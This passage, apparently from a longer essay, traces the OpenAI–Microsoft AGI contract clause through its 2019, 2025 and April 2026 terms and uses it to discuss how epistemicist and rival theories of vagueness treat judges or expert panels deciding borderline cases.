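For several years, a great deal of money for OpenAI and Microsoft depended on where AGI begins. In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

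VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reports that the directors of OpenAI's own nonprofit would determine when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. Declaring AGI early would therefore have freed OpenAI from a commercial obligation, and the vague definition gave the board wide discretion.

A later agreement reportedly narrowed it by adding the $100 billion profit condition, which The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* attributes to a report by The Information. Neither company's public statements give this figure. Even with a specific figure, somebody would have had to estimate what a system could earn, because in the wording that Willison reproduces, OpenAI's systems needed only the *ability* to generate the profits.

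In October 2025 the companies changed who decides. Under the new agreement, as Microsoft (2025) described it, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition and the process remained the same, according to Microsoft, without saying what the definition was. Then on 27 April, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced another set of terms in matching statements:

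| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive rights until AGI | through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Cloud services that can offer OpenAI's models | only Microsoft's for API access, until AGI | any provider |
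| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned |

The April statements do not mention AGI. They describe the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the clause was dead. That is the natural reading for the payments, but it is less certain for the rest of the clause because the statements do not mention research methods. Brockman later supported Willison's reading. When reporters at the launch of Astra asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the current board, does not mention any power to decide when AGI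 has arrived.

The expert panel would have removed OpenAI's advantage in judging its own case, but not the vagueness. In a clear case, the experts could have verified AGI in the ordinary sense of finding out that it had been achieved. If epistemicism is right, no number of tests would have let them do this in a borderline case, so they would have needed a rule for deciding without knowing.

The choice of rule could have been expensive for OpenAI. In the earlier example, a panel that insisted on knowledge would wait for a score of 66.3. If the panel only required AGI to be more likely than not, and spread its confidence about the threshold evenly from 56 to 68, it would verify AGI at any score above 62. If the best system improved by 8 points a year, the stricter rule would delay verification by about six and a half months, during which OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft.

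Fixed dates avoid the problem, since both companies can tell when 2030 is over. Schiffer points out that precision is not always an improvement. He thinks it would be disastrous to replace "beyond reasonable doubt" with an explicit criterion, but that nobody could tell from a law against "abominable and detestable crimes against nature" which acts were crimes. A date suits this contract because companies need to know in advance how long they will be paying each other. But unlike the 2019 terms, the dates don't keep AGI out of a commercial licence.

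### Leaving hard cases to judges

Lawmakers often choose vague words deliberately. They may disagree about the hard cases, or expect later judges to know more about them. The philosopher Scott Soames argued that epistemicists cannot explain why this is useful. In his example, a judge has to decide whether a rule against vehicles in a park covers skateboards. She has a reason to allow them if the town passed the rule to reduce pollution, but a reason to keep them out if it wanted to prevent accidents on crowded paths.

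Soames thinks that "vehicle" leaves open whether skateboards count, so the judge can follow the purpose of the rule. On the epistemicist's view, he says, the rule already covers skateboards or it does not, and the judge's first duty is to apply the law as it stands. Since she can't know whether it covers them, she has to go by what is more probable. Skateboards are more like clear cases of vehicles, such as cars, than like things that are clearly not vehicles, such as the number 7. So she would have to ban them in both towns, whatever the rule's purpose.

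Silk (2019), in *Theories of vagueness and theories of law*, replies that the lawmakers' purpose in using a word may help fix its meaning. Epistemicists already say that meaning depends on the whole pattern of usage in ways nobody can survey, and for all anyone knows, this includes the lawmakers' purpose. Evidence about the purpose would then be evidence about where the cutoff lies, so an epistemicist judge could reasonably reach different verdicts in the two towns. Lawmakers could leave hard cases to her for the same reasons as before.

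The same could apply to laws about AGI. Suppose one statute requires a security review of every AGI, and another compensates workers replaced by AGI. A borderline system is superb at breaking into computers but mediocre at office work. On Silk's account, a judge could have good grounds for counting it as AGI under the security statute but not under the compensation statute. "AGI" might then have a different cutoff in each statute. Epistemicists can accept this if the word has one cutoff for each of its senses.

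This answers Soames, but only by relying on the least understood part of epistemicism, which is how usage determines meaning. Silk claims only that epistemicists have no reason to rule out the possibility that a law's purpose moves the cutoff.

Endicott disagrees more deeply, holding that in some cases the law requires neither answer because vague words have no boundaries for a judge to find. Courts therefore cannot always decide cases by giving effect to the law, nor can they always treat like cases alike. They still have to end disputes, which he regards as a separate and important duty. He thinks that if epistemicism were true, his view would be wrong, because there would always be a right answer about whether a law applied.

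Silk denies that this follows, because a fact about a word's meaning need not settle what a judge must do. A legal system might let judges rule either way in borderline cases, and a ruling might give the word a new exact meaning from then on. There would then be no single right way to rule, even if the word had an unknown cutoff beforehand. Silk's suggestion is consistent, and it makes the epistemicist's judge behave very much like Endicott's. The two views would differ only about what the law was before the ruling. If a company had already released a borderline system, an epistemicist would say that it either was or was not breaking the law, while Endicott would say that the law had not settled the question. Either way, the company could not have known, so it has the same complaint about unfairness. Silk likewise thinks that if vagueness threatens the rule of law, it does so whichever theory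 of vagueness is correct.

Schiffer goes further and holds that learning epistemicism was true would not help a judge at all. She would learn that the law either applied or did not, and that nobody could find out which. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt objected that believing epistemicism might affect how hard she works. A judge who believes that every question has an answer may keep studying a difficult case, while one who believes that some questions have none may give up too soon and turn to considerations outside the law.

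Schiffer answers that it would be irrational for the judge to keep searching once she knows the case is borderline. That is right, but Greenawalt's point concerns a judge who does not know this yet. She still has the same reason to keep looking on either theory, because the case may turn out not to be borderline. The panel of experts would have been in the same position with a new model. Whatever its members thought about vagueness, the panel should have kept testing as long as another result might show that the model was clearly AGI or clearly not.

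When the evidence can't show whether the threshold has been crossed, a judge or panel needs the authority to decide more than it needs to know the answer. The panel's ruling would settle what the companies owe each other even if it put the threshold in the wrong place, just as a court's final judgment is binding even if the court made a mistake.

Whether the panel can be mistaken depends on how the contract defines AGI. If the companies define it by what a system can do and make the panel's verdict final, the panel can still be wrong. If they instead agree that "AGI" means whatever the panel declares to be AGI, the panel cannot be wrong, because there is no separate fact for it to verify.
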